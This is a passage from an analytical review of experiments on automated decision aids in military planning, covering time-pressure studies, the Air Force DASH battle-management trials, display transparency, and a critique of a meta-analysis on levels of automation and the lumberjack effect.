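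Mitchell and colleagues judged the passive timeline, an information aid, to be the only version without a major drawback. The experiment could in principle compare the timeline with automatic firing, since it included both and gave the computer outdated orders. It could not compare the timeline with recommendations in the same way, because the researchers included no deliberately wrong advice among the suggested delays. Eight errors among 12 people are too few to settle either comparison.

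### Matching missiles to missions against the clock

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues let people decide when to use the computer's help, whereas the drone operators had no choice about which aid they used. Participants planned a Tomahawk strike by pairing missiles on several ships with missions. Each missile needed the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. Among the permitted pairings, planners were to favour high-priority missions, missiles with a better chance of hitting, and ships due back in port soon. There were more missions than missiles, so every plan left some missions out.

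Planners could look through the missiles and missions, compare them, and make each match by hand. They could also select a criterion, ask the computer for a solution, and keep or change the result. The researchers told them that the computer's solution would always obey the rules on warheads and navigation but would probably not be the best available. Planners therefore had to check whether the computer's plan was good enough, but not whether it followed the rules.

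Boussemart and colleagues analysed results from 16 people, most of them MIT students. Everyone did two five-minute scenarios, in varying order. One ran without interruption, but in the other, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' priorities. Planners then had 90 seconds to revise the strike.

The odds of making more calls to the computer were twice as high in the scenario with new orders (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42, p = .01). Neither overall performance nor strategy differed significantly between the scenarios. The researchers measured strategy by counting three common sequences of actions, such as browsing, selecting and creating a match.

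Boussemart and colleagues concluded that time pressure makes people use automation more, but the new orders also made people plan twice, giving them a second opportunity to ask the computer for help. Suppose a planner asks for help with any given plan with probability *p*, regardless of time pressure. The odds of asking at least once are *p* / (1 − *p*) for one plan and [1 − (1 − *p*)²] / (1 − *p*)² for two. With *p* = 0.4, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1.78, a factor of 2.7. The factor is at least 2 for any value of *p*.

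The doubling is therefore about what one would expect if time pressure had no effect. The researchers checked that people behaved alike in both scenarios during the first three and a half minutes, so the new orders probably caused the extra calls. But this check cannot show whether the cause was time pressure or the need for a second plan. A better control would have been another group given the same new orders with plenty of time to carry them out.

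The interviews suggest that pressure can also keep people from using an aid. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer when the orders changed, but had felt too rushed to think of it. Some refused to use it because they did not know the algorithm and expected to do better themselves. An experienced Air Force officer, by contrast, was happy with a computer plan that was good enough. The participant with the best result under pressure asked for the computer's plan and then reassigned two missiles.

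That last approach, improving a plan that already obeys the rules, may be the best use of such an aid, but one person's success is only anecdotal evidence. The experiment had no group with an information aid alone and no planted errors. The computer never broke a hard rule, so the experiment could not test whether people would notice if it did.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams build AI tools, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation, try them in simulated combat. These events are much closer to current practice than the student experiments because the participants are professionals and the tools compute their own advice instead of following a script.

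The first event took place in Las Vegas in April 2025 with American and Canadian participants. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025), the officer in charge said the event showed that machine support could greatly reduce decision time and improve decisions. The second, in July, dealt with matching weapons to targets, which can mean choosing a combination such as weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link to connect them. The tools produced a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

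Deb Henley of the service's public affairs staff, who wrote the official accounts, reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. The tools were about as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single change to its algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent.

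Other officials described the same event differently. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold difference in plans per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the team behind the experiments, put the gain in speed at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. The smaller figure might include the time people spent reading and choosing plans, which would make it more useful because a plan has no effect until someone accepts it.

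Claude also said that the AI plans were not necessarily all workable. The mistakes were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right sensor in certain weather, and he expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The tools could still have been as accurate as people, as claimed, since people make unworkable plans too. But a battle manager who is given a plan, rather than building it, has to work out what went into it and can easily overlook a missing sensor if the rest of the plan makes sense.

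The number of options also makes checking harder. Two of the software teams each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of those were valid, about 90 per problem were not. A person who spent ten seconds on each option would need about 50 minutes for one problem, several times longer than solving it without AI. In practice, people must rely on the ranking and read only the top few. The most important figures are therefore how often the top options were valid and how often the battle manager noticed when they were not, but the Air Force published neither.

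In the third event, in September 2025, people and AI tools had to produce complete courses of action, with routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took around 19 minutes and 48 percent of their options were viable and tactically valid, while the AI tools took less than a minute and the best of them reached 97 percent. Organisers saw no hallucinations (outputs that a model invents). One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave crews something to build on.

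On these figures, a crew that accepted every plan from the best tool without reading it would do far better than one that planned alone. In the 2007 targeting task, by contrast, copying the aid would have lowered accuracy. If the 48 percent is typical of how well staffs handle hard problems at short notice, the case for decision automation is strong, and warnings from easier tasks may not apply.

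This result may not be typical. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately taken people outside their normal training and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyber and naval forces. One had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. In addition, the comparison is between the best tool and people's overall result, and the Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores.

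People and machines received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and tables of weapons data. But Ohlund mentioned that the company behind the 97 percent tool had first cleaned the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. People had to absorb the original under pressure, and often forgot or misremembered it. Some of the tool's advantage may therefore have come from well-organised information rather than its ability to plan. A third group, given the cleaned data in a searchable display but no proposed plans, would have shown how much of the advantage came from the information.

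The 97 percent figure also doesn't cover part of what Claude had worried about, because the simulation did not fully include weather. People announced its effects themselves, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. A tool that would choose the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions could therefore have passed this test.

More basically, the 97 and 48 percent figures describe the plans that machines and people produced, not the decisions people made after seeing the machines' plans. The break-even formula requires people's scores with good and with bad recommendations, and the Air Force has released neither. Its accounts describe no information-only condition and no planted errors. The DASH results can show that AI planning is faster, and sometimes better, than planning without it, but not how much worse crews do with a wrong plan than with a good information display.

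Researchers may not need to plant errors, because a tool that is valid 70 percent of the time already makes many errors. Experts could mark each plan after the event, and the researchers could then count how often crews chose an unworkable plan, repaired one or rejected a good one. The Air Force's human-performance researchers already collect data on the crews, so they would mostly need to score the crews' choices as well as the plans.

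The series continued in May 2026, when the Air Force tested several AI tools together. Ohlund said that the analysis was unfinished but that early trends again showed much faster decisions (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). In July, crews did baseline runs and runs with companies' tools, and software gave them measurements after each trial. *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley) reports no figures for speed or for the share of workable plans. Lieutenant Colonel Corey Ellsworth, who helps run the events, said the framework was meant to move proven tools onto the classified networks that crews would use in a war.

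## Recommendations shown with the information behind them

Showing a recommendation with the information behind it might combine the speed of a decision aid with the safety of an information aid. Researchers call a display transparent to the extent that it shows the data, reasons or expected results behind the aid's advice. In Crocoll and Coury's 1990 experiment, adding the aircraft's status to a recommendation recovered less than half of the accuracy lost when the aid was wrong. Later experiments tested displays with more information, mostly in tasks where the operator decides which aircraft or uncrewed vehicle to send.

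### Reassigning surveillance aircraft

In *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation*, published seven years after Rovira's sensor-to-shooter experiment, Rovira, Cross and colleagues (2014) had 17 people reroute surveillance aircraft at short notice. Participants worked unaided, with a decision aid, or with the same kind of aid plus contextual information, under lower and higher task demands. The aid was right 80 percent of the time. The researchers measured how much surveillance coverage the new routes achieved and how long they took to plan.

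According to *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), the "contextual information" on the display covered the factors that the aid used, rather than the raw data. These factors included travel time, coverage of the target, and exposure to threats and weather. The display coloured each one green if the information was fully reliable, yellow if it was partly reliable, and red if it had deteriorated because it was old or because conditions had degraded a sensor. If the aid proposed a route based on an old weather report, for example, a red weather entry would show the operator which input to doubt.

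Correct advice improved coverage over working unaided. Wrong advice reduced performance, but by less when the colours were shown. Chen and colleagues reported this benefit of the colours for the more demanding version of the task, which is encouraging because busy operators have the least time to check an aid.

An invented example shows why such a panel could work so well. Out of 100 recommendations, 20 are wrong, and a red entry accompanies 16 of those and 16 of the 80 correct ones. An operator who checks only when something is red makes 32 checks instead of 100 and could still catch 16 of the 20 errors. How much the experiment proves therefore depends on how often a red entry accompanied good advice. If it rarely did, people could have learned to reject the aid's advice whenever they saw red, without thinking about weather or threats.

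The panel can show that a weather report is old, but every entry may still be green when the aid has weighed good data in a way that no longer suits the commander's priorities. Nobody in the experiment saw the colours without a recommendation, so the results can't show whether the recommendation was worth keeping.

### Three levels of transparency

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model of what a transparent display should contain. They adapted it from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, which distinguishes perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Their model applies these three steps to the aid.

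| Level | What the display shows | Example on screen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the aid is trying to do and what it proposes | A dashed line on the map marks a vehicle's proposed route and becomes solid once the operator confirms it |
| 2 | Why it proposes this, including the constraints it considered | Vehicles that can arrive sooner have larger icons, and opacity shows how well each one suits the task |
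| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | A timeline shows how long each vehicle would need, and wide margins around a projected path mark uncertainty |

In the level 2 example, the operator can see at a glance why the aid did not recommend the nearest vehicle. Its icon is large, but it is faint because the vehicle lacks the right equipment.

The transparency levels are separate from the ten levels of automation. An aid that names a single option is at level 4 on the automation scale, however much of its reasoning it shows. Designers also don't have to include the transparency levels in order. Chen and colleagues thought that an operator in a hurry might need only the proposal and its expected result, not the reasons.

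They wanted transparency to help people accept more of the good advice and reject more of the bad, and experiments can score the two separately. They did not expect transparency always to raise trust, since people should trust an aid less if a display reveals that it is unreliable.

### Showing the aid's calculations

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, published in 2024, reports an experiment with 131 undergraduates. On each trial, they chose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send to a search area. The better choice depended on arrival time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and the weight of each factor changed from mission to mission. Map symbols marked conditions, such as rain, that would affect a vehicle if they lay on its route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75 percent of the time. Participants had 25 seconds to accept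 the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and then learned whether they and the aid had been right.

Each participant did 100 trials with a basic display and 100 with a fuller one, in varying order. The basic display, roughly level 1 of the transparency model, showed how heavily the aid had weighted each factor. The fuller one, which covered all three levels, added bar graphs of each vehicle's scores, with symbols and numbers for every condition the aid had used.

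In an invented example where only arrival time matters, Vehicle 1 would arrive in 30 minutes and Vehicle 2 in 34, but rain on Vehicle 1's route adds 8 minutes, so Vehicle 2 is the right choice. An aid that misses the rain recommends Vehicle 1. Nothing looks wrong on the basic display, but the fuller display shows a bar of 30 for Vehicle 1 with no rain symbol above it. If the aid had added 2 minutes for the rain instead of 8, the symbol would appear with the wrong number beside it. Either way, the operator has to compare the graph with the map to find the error.

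Half of the participants also saw how confident the aid was. The figures below are for the 64 who did not.

| | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when the advice was right | 85% | 91% |
| Correct choices when the advice was wrong | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct choice | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

The fuller display helped people accept correct advice but barely helped them reject wrong advice. The other 67 participants showed the same pattern. Over 100 trials, the fuller display prevented about 4.5 errors on the 75 trials with correct advice and 0.25 errors on the 25 with wrong advice.

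The fuller display still made the aid much more useful. In 20 practice trials without advice, this group had chosen correctly 84 percent of the time. Average accuracy with the aid was about 82 percent on the basic display and 86.5 percent on the fuller one. By the break-even formula, with the basic display the aid would need to be right 92 percent of the time to improve on the practice score, but only 61 percent of the time with the fuller one. Practice scores come from beginners, so both thresholds are probably too low.

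With the fuller display, the gap in performance between right and wrong advice grew from 13 points to 18, but only because people did better when the advice was right. If the gap were used to measure automation bias, this improvement would look like greater gullibility, so the gap alone is a poor measure of harm.

However, people also agreed with the aid more readily when they had the fuller display. The researchers separated how well people could tell good advice from bad (sensitivity, or *d′*) from how readily they agreed overall (bias, or *c*, where a negative number means a leaning towards agreement). With the fuller display, sensitivity rose from 1.79 to 2.18 and bias moved from −0.23 to −0.40. Under the standard model for these measures, the gain in sensitivity alone would have raised accuracy on wrong-advice trials by about six points, but the stronger leaning towards agreement cancelled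 most of that increase.

Whether this was a mistake depends on what errors cost. If the aid has reliability *r*, and accepting wrong advice is *k* times as bad as rejecting correct advice, the same model gives the best bias as

*c* = ln[*k*(1 − *r*) / *r*] / *d′*.

With *r* = 0.75 and all errors equally bad, the best bias is −0.61 for the basic display and −0.50 for the fuller one. The students were therefore less inclined to agree with the recommendations than they should have been on both displays, though the fuller one brought them closer to the best value. If accepting wrong advice is three times as bad as rejecting good advice, the best bias is zero. If it is ten times as bad, a person with the fuller display should reject about 95 percent of wrong recommendations, even at the expense of rejecting about 30 percent of good ones.

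The students had no reason to behave that way, because choosing the wrong vehicle counted the same whichever one the aid had recommended. In targeting, following wrong advice might kill friendly troops, so a display that makes people more likely to accept advice could be dangerous even if it raises their average score. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* similarly warns designers that greater transparency may lead people to rely too much on incorrect advice.

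Trust in the aid also rose with the fuller display, from 2.3 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, although the aid was equally reliable in both blocks. The added trust may have been justified, since people were making better use of the aid, but it isn't evidence that they had become better at judging when to trust it.

### The same information with and without a recommendation

That experiment always included a recommendation, so nobody could tell whether the fuller display would have worked as well without one. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this with 142 students at the University of Western Australia, using nearly the same task. One group of 46 had no added information, 48 saw bar graphs of the vehicles' final scores, and another 48 also saw how the system had calculated those scores. Each person did 60 trials with a recommendation and 60 without, in varying order, and had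 up to a minute for each choice.

The recommendation was wrong on 17.5 percent of trials, always because of a calculation error. On the matching trials without a recommendation, people who had the graphs saw the same kind of error in them. These errors were serious enough to point to the wrong vehicle, so this comes close to the fair test that the 2007 targeting experiment may have lacked. On some other trials the graphs contained a harmless error, so people could not just reject the recommendation whenever they spotted a mistake.

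The table shows the share of correct choices over all trials, with the two groups that had graphs combined. The figures for people without graphs are estimates based on the published averages and test results.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No added information | About 84% | About 86% |
| Added information | 86% | 91% |

People did best when they had both the information and a recommendation. When both were imperfect in the same way, adding the recommendation raised average accuracy by about five points. These results go against the researchers' prediction that information would help more without a recommendation, because people who have to make the choice themselves have more reason to study the graphs. They also go against the advice Rovira and colleagues gave designers in 2007.

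With the graphs on screen, people also made correct choices faster when they had a recommendation (17.0 seconds) than when they did not (18.9 seconds). The graphs slowed people down, but how much depended on the design. Averaged over both blocks, correct choices took 14.2 seconds without graphs, 19.9 with graphs of the final scores and 15.7 with graphs of the scores and the calculations. People were faster when the calculations were shown, probably because they could compare the symbols in the display with those on the map instead of redoing the sums. Their workload was also lower with this fuller display than with the simpler one, although Chen and colleagues had expected more information to mean more work.

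The researchers concluded that added information improved choices only when a recommendation came with it. The evidence for "only" is weak. The benefit was statistically significant with recommendations and not significant without them, but the difference between the two benefits was not significant (*p* = .28), so the graphs may have helped about equally in both cases.

Part of the apparent benefit of the graphs may come from having to look for errors on every trial. After each choice, people with graphs had to state whether the information in them was accurate, and then learned whether they were right. People without graphs looked at a blank screen for the same three seconds. A real display would not normally require users to check for errors, although it may be worth adding that requirement.

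Those answers also give some evidence that people study information more closely when they have no recommendation, though the effect appears tiny in this task. Participants judged the information correctly on 94 percent of trials without a recommendation and 93 percent with one. The difference was significant (*p* = .04), but it amounts to less than one extra mistake per person over 60 trials.

The averages don't show how well people did when the advice was wrong, which matters most for safety. If people with both graphs and a recommendation were right on 94 percent of trials with correct advice, an overall score of 91 percent means that they were right on about 77 percent of trials with incorrect advice. If they were right on 96 percent of trials with correct advice, the figure falls to about 67 percent. The article's supplement analyses acceptance and rejection separately. According to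 the summary in the main text, people with the graphs were better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree, which repeats the pattern from 2024. The five-point gain is a good argument for combining a recommendation with information when all errors are about equally serious, but a much weaker one when following bad advice is the most serious error.

### Does the display give the error away?

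In the recent experiments, information made recommendations more useful, which seems to conflict with Crocoll and Coury's results. Scoring correct and wrong advice separately removes most of the conflict. In the 2024 experiment, the gain came almost entirely from correct advice, where the 1990 participants had almost no room to improve. On wrong advice, Crocoll and Coury's status display recovered six points, compared with a gain of one point in 2024. Six points amount to about half an error per person, so the two gains may not differ reliably.

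Other vehicle experiments gave mixed but similar results. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that a fuller display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 94 percent but had no overall effect on rejection of wrong advice. People with the fuller display rejected wrong advice less often when the aid was more reliable, a pattern similar to the paradox in the 2007 targeting results. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, described in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, greater transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

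Time pressure does not explain these results. In 2024, people took about 11 of the 25 seconds allowed, and in 2025 they used less than a third of the minute allowed. They mostly stopped checking before they had to. A tighter limit could still make things worse. An operator with only ten seconds, as in the sensor-to-shooter task, would not have had time to use graphs that take 15 seconds.

How easily people could check the recommendations explains more. Crocoll and Coury's participants could check the aircraft by eye, and they rejected 80 percent of wrong recommendations even without the status display. In the vehicle task, people had to compare numbers and symbols in different parts of the screen, and they rejected 72 or 73 percent of wrong recommendations. That task had only two options, so rejecting the wrong one meant choosing the right one. In the 2007 targeting task, a person who rejected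 a wrong pairing still had to find the correct one among several others.

Whether the added information makes an error stand out seems to matter most. A status label may just repeat the aid's mistake. When the aid has missed something, the clue in the vehicle graphs is a missing symbol, so a person who looks only at the graph sees a tidy calculation that supports the recommendation. In contrast, the red and yellow entries in the surveillance task drew attention to the weak input without requiring anyone to compare two displays.

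*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared information about the situation with explanations of the advice. The study used data from 180 people recruited online, who decided, as a spacecraft commander, whether to land a probe on Mars. Participants looked at six charts of the planned descent and made a first decision. They then saw the aid's recommendation and made a final one, with no time limit. The aid was right 60 percent of the time and failed under particular weather conditions.

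Some people saw only the charts and the recommendation. Others also got a one-sentence explanation, or screens describing the probe's position, the weather and the expected angle of entry, or both. The explanation always supported the aid's advice. When the advice was wrong, the explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the advice, so a careful reader could notice that the reason was bad.

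Final decisions were correct about 70 percent of the time without added information and about 80 percent with any of the three additions. Agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40 percent, so people with unlimited time and relevant information still accepted a large share of that advice. The explanation and the situation screens improved accuracy about equally, but people who got only the explanation changed their minds to match the aid slightly more often. Those who saw the situation screens were better at identifying the conditions in which the aid failed.

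This fits the idea that people need to see the circumstances behind an error more than they need an argument for the recommendation. But participants who saw the situation screens also got extra help. After viewing the screens, they judged whether conditions were safe enough for a landing, and the aid then always gave the correct answer. When the aid later made a wrong recommendation, people could notice that it did not fit the earlier answer. Also, the results for people with no added information and for those with only the situation screens came from earlier experiments, so the four groups were not fully comparable.

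The table sets out how an error would appear in each experiment.

| Experiment | What the display added | Sign of an error | Effect when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | The aircraft's status | None if the status was wrong too, except the aircraft itself | Accuracy rose from 80% to 86% |
| Rovira and colleagues (2014) | The condition of the aid's inputs | A yellow or red entry | Part of the loss disappeared |
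| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | The aid's calculations | A missing symbol or a wrong number | Accuracy rose from 72% to 73% |
| Srivastava and Feigh | The situation, an explanation, or both | Bad weather on a screen, or a weak reason | Agreement fell towards 40% |

Four experiments with different tasks cannot prove this account, and the surveillance study in particular was small. A direct test would use one task and one set of errors, and vary only how clearly the display revealed those errors. For example, the graph in the vehicle task could use an empty outline to mark each condition on the route that the aid had left out.

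However, a program that could draw the outline would already have the data on the rain and could include it in the calculation. A fact that the aid lacks altogether is harder to handle, like the empty ammunition stock in the earlier artillery example. Chen and colleagues described a partial solution in a robot designed to accompany soldiers on foot. Its display would put a blue icon of a radio mast on the map where the robot needed more information about signal strength. An artillery aid could similarly list "ammunition: unknown" beside A3, and a person who had heard the radio report could fill it in. This works only for gaps that the designers foresaw.

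Extra information can also be unnecessary. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), people had to find a hostile ship and work out what it was doing. Showing the aid's reasoning affected how long they took, so they evidently read it, but it did not make them more accurate. One explanation the researchers offered is that people could interpret a ship's behaviour well enough on their own once the aid had drawn their attention to it. When they picked the right ship, they also identified its behaviour correctly 93 percent of the time. Another possible explanation is that they were already remembering too much to use the reasons.

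All of these experiments used scripted errors, and most used students or other novices. In the two vehicle experiments, participants also found out after every trial whether the recommendation had been right, which real operators seldom learn so quickly. Studies with experts, including nuclear plant operators and soldiers, have generally found that transparency helps, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. But those experts often supervised an automatic system and stepped in when necessary, so the studies provide little evidence about accepting or rejecting a particular recommendation.

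### Supporting the decision before recommending an answer

A person who sees the recommendation first has to work backwards to find reasons to accept or reject it. Another approach is to help the person build a judgment from the start. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), Zhang and colleagues tested this with 32 professional pilots on diversions, in which a flight cannot continue as planned and the crew has to choose another airport. They compared an aid that recommended airports with "continuous support", which helped pilots keep track of their options as the flight went on.

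Suppose a passenger falls ill and the flight crew has to divert. A recommending aid would name an airport only at that point. Continuous support might already have shown the crew that fog was forming at one nearby airport and that the runway at another would be too short if it rained. The crew would then already know most of what it needs, and might also remember that only one of the cities has a suitable hospital, a factor the aid might not include.

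Zhang and colleagues found that continuous support could help pilots reason forwards and think beyond the limits of the system. Pilots decided faster when this support was combined with recommendations, although their forward reasoning could also be disrupted. The best arrangement may therefore still include a recommendation, if it arrives after the person has begun to form a view.

Continuous support requires time before the decision. A diverting crew may have that time, as may a Tomahawk operator whose missiles are already circling. An operator with only ten seconds to act after a launcher appears on the map can benefit only if the display has already been tracking which artillery units are in range, loaded and free to fire.

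## Pooled results and the dispute over them

Most of the experiments on information and decision aids were small, and they used different tasks, aids and scores. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey statistically combined 18 experiments on automation in a meta-analysis. They tested whether aids that take over more of a task help people more when the aids work and leave people worse off when they fail. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

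To compare such different experiments, they ranked the conditions in each one by degree of automation. An aid ranked higher if it did more of a given step, if it supported a later stage of the task, or both. Unaided work always ranked lowest. In the launcher example, the single recommendation would rank highest, followed by the list of distances and then the bare map.

The ranks give only an order, so the step from map to list may be much larger or smaller than the step from list to recommendation. Some aids also can't be ranked. For example, one aid might compute every distance and remove every pairing that is out of range, but recommend nothing, while another only marks three artillery units as worth considering. The first does a lot of an early step and the second does a little of a later step, so neither is clearly more automated. None of the 18 experiments compared aids like these.

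### How the ranks become a correlation

The original articles rarely reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions by performance and treated any two that did not differ significantly as tied. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree and runs from −1 to 1.

To find tau, one takes every pair of conditions and checks whether the one with more automation also had the better performance. If *A* pairs agree, *D* disagree and *T* are tied, out of *N* pairs in total, then

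tau = (*A* − *D*) / √[*N* × (*N* − *T*)].

An experiment with a manual baseline, an information aid and a decision aid has three pairs. The table shows some possible results.

| Performance, from worst to best | Agree | Disagree | Tied | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, information aid, decision aid | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Manual and information aid tied, then decision aid | 2 | 0 | 1 | .82 |
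| Manual, then both aids tied | 2 | 0 | 1 | .82 |
| Manual, decision aid, information aid | 2 | 1 | 0 | .33 |
| Decision aid, information aid, manual | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1.00 |

A tau of .82 can arise when only the decision aid helps, but also when the decision aid is no better than the information aid and a designer would have no reason to add the recommendation. A high tau therefore doesn't show that recommendations help more than information.

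In Crocoll and Coury's air-defence experiment, the three aided groups responded faster than the unaided group but did not differ significantly from one another. Of the six pairs of groups, three agree and three are tied, so tau is 3 / √(6 × 3) = .71, the value in the meta-analysis. The experiment therefore counts as strong evidence that more automation improves routine performance, even though the three aids tied. The sensor-to-shooter experiment has a value of .84. Five conditions give that value if three of them tie and all the other pairs agree, in which case at least one aid must have outperformed another.

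The method also ignores effect size and sample size. A significant gain of 2 points counts as much as a gain of 40, and a large loss counts as a tie if the experiment had too few people to make it significant.

Tau averaged .51 for routine performance over 16 experiments. It averaged −.34 over nine experiments for return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do the task themselves after an aid stops working, and −.29 over 11 experiments for situation awareness. People also tended to report less workload with more automation (−.24 over 12 experiments), but this was just short of statistical significance.

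The evidence for the benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the drawbacks. The p value was .0005 for routine performance, .031 for return-to-manual performance and .049 for situation awareness. These came from one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. One-tailed tests are defensible when researchers make the prediction in advance, but two-tailed tests would give about .06 and .10 for the two drawbacks. The return-to-manual result also depends heavily on one experiment, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), which had the most extreme possible value, −1. Without it, the average shrinks to −.25 and is no longer significant even on a one-tailed test (p = .07).

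Onnasch and colleagues concluded that no intermediate degree of automation offers benefits without drawbacks, because each increase adds some risk. They thought the risk grew most when an aid went from analysing information to selecting an action. They advised designers to keep people at least partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those people may have to take over from the aid.

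### Where the −.90 comes from

Six of the experiments compared aids on both sides of that boundary. Among these six, tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. The −.90 comes from only two experiments, and neither value measures the effect of wrong advice, so the −.90 is not strong evidence that wrong recommendations do more harm than wrong information.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
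|---|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury (1990) | .71 | – | – |
| Sarter and Schroeder (2001) | 1.00 | – | – |
| Rovira and colleagues (2007) | .84 | – | – |
| Cummings and Mitchell (2007) | 0 | – | 0 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues (2011) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Manzey and colleagues (2012) | .91 | −.82 | −.71 |

The two return-to-manual values average −.91, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. The six routine values average .74 rather than the published .68, but this discrepancy makes little difference.

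Onnasch and Manzey helped run both experiments behind the −.90. In both, participants managed faults in a simulated process-control system and did not choose targets or weapons. The two results may well be right, but two experiments by overlapping teams are weak evidence for a boundary that is supposed to hold across aviation, medicine and military command.

The other four experiments have no return-to-manual value because they did not measure how people coped after an aid broke down. The failure measure therefore leaves out the accuracy that people lost to wrong advice in the sensor-to-shooter experiment. That loss could have been included under situation awareness, because the meta-analysis counted following wrong advice as an indirect sign that people had lost track of the situation. But the situation awareness column is also blank for Rovira, Crocoll and Coury, and Sarter and Schroeder.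 The meta-analysis therefore includes no measure of the harm done by wrong advice in these three experiments, although researchers often cite them as evidence of it.

The targeting and icing studies therefore have to be judged by their own results, and citing the −.90 as a pooled estimate of those results would be a mistake.

### Losing an aid and being misled by it

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later defended the lumberjack effect in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, where they counted an aid as failing both when it stops working and when it makes errors. Either failure can lead to a wrong decision, but the two require different things of the person using the aid.

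If the artillery aid goes blank just as the launcher appears, the operator knows at once that they have to read the map and apply the rules without help. How well this goes depends on whether the operator still has the skill and already knows roughly where the units are. If the aid instead stays on and recommends E2-A5 when the right answer is E2-A3, the operator gets no signal to take over. Without a prompt to check, even an expert who could solve the map in four seconds may accept the error.

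A person can therefore be good at coping when the aid breaks down but bad at catching its errors, or the reverse. Regular practice without the aid should help with breakdowns, but it won't necessarily make people check advice that looks normal. A display that exposes bad inputs should help them catch errors, but it is no use if the whole system is down.

Breakdowns and wrong advice also differ in how often they happen. Suppose that an aid is out of service for 10 of 1,000 decisions and gives wrong advice on 50 of the others. If each kind of failure lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with unaided work, breakdowns cause 1.5 extra wrong decisions and wrong advice causes 7.5. If an aid is nearly always right but depends on a fragile data link, breakdowns could easily cause more errors than wrong advice. A designer needs figures for both kinds of failure, but the meta-analysis provides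 evidence only about breakdowns.

In 2019, Tatasciore and colleagues tested both failures in a simulated submarine task. Students tracked the position and behaviour of other vessels, either unaided or with one of two aids. One aid had a low degree of automation and gathered and analysed information, while the other had a high degree and recommended decisions. Late in the task, the aid either disappeared unexpectedly or gave incorrect advice.

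While the aids worked, the recommending aid improved performance more than the information aid did, and only the recommending aid reduced workload. The information aid improved performance moderately but lowered situation awareness compared with having no aid. Both aids worsened performance on other, unaided tasks by about the same amount. When people knew that an aid was gone, they could take over the task, whichever aid they had used. They also coped when the recommending aid gave incorrect advice.

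On these results, the recommending aid was better, contrary to the pattern in the meta-analysis and the 2007 targeting experiment. But the students had only recently learned the manual task and had little time to lose their skill, so the experiment can't show how a crew would manage after a year of relying on recommendations. Still, it shows that giving recommendations instead of information need not bring an added disadvantage, even in the kind of student experiment that supplied most of the evidence for one.

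### Doubts about ranking automation at all

David Kaber, who had co-written four of the 18 experiments, questioned the usefulness of levels of automation in a 2018 article. He was concerned that experiments on the same levels gave inconsistent results. He also thought that models based on how an individual processes information might not describe how operators behave in complex systems, where teamwork and trust matter too. But he did not want to abandon levels, and in his 2019 slides, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, he called for descriptions of how people respond to each level, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks for designers.

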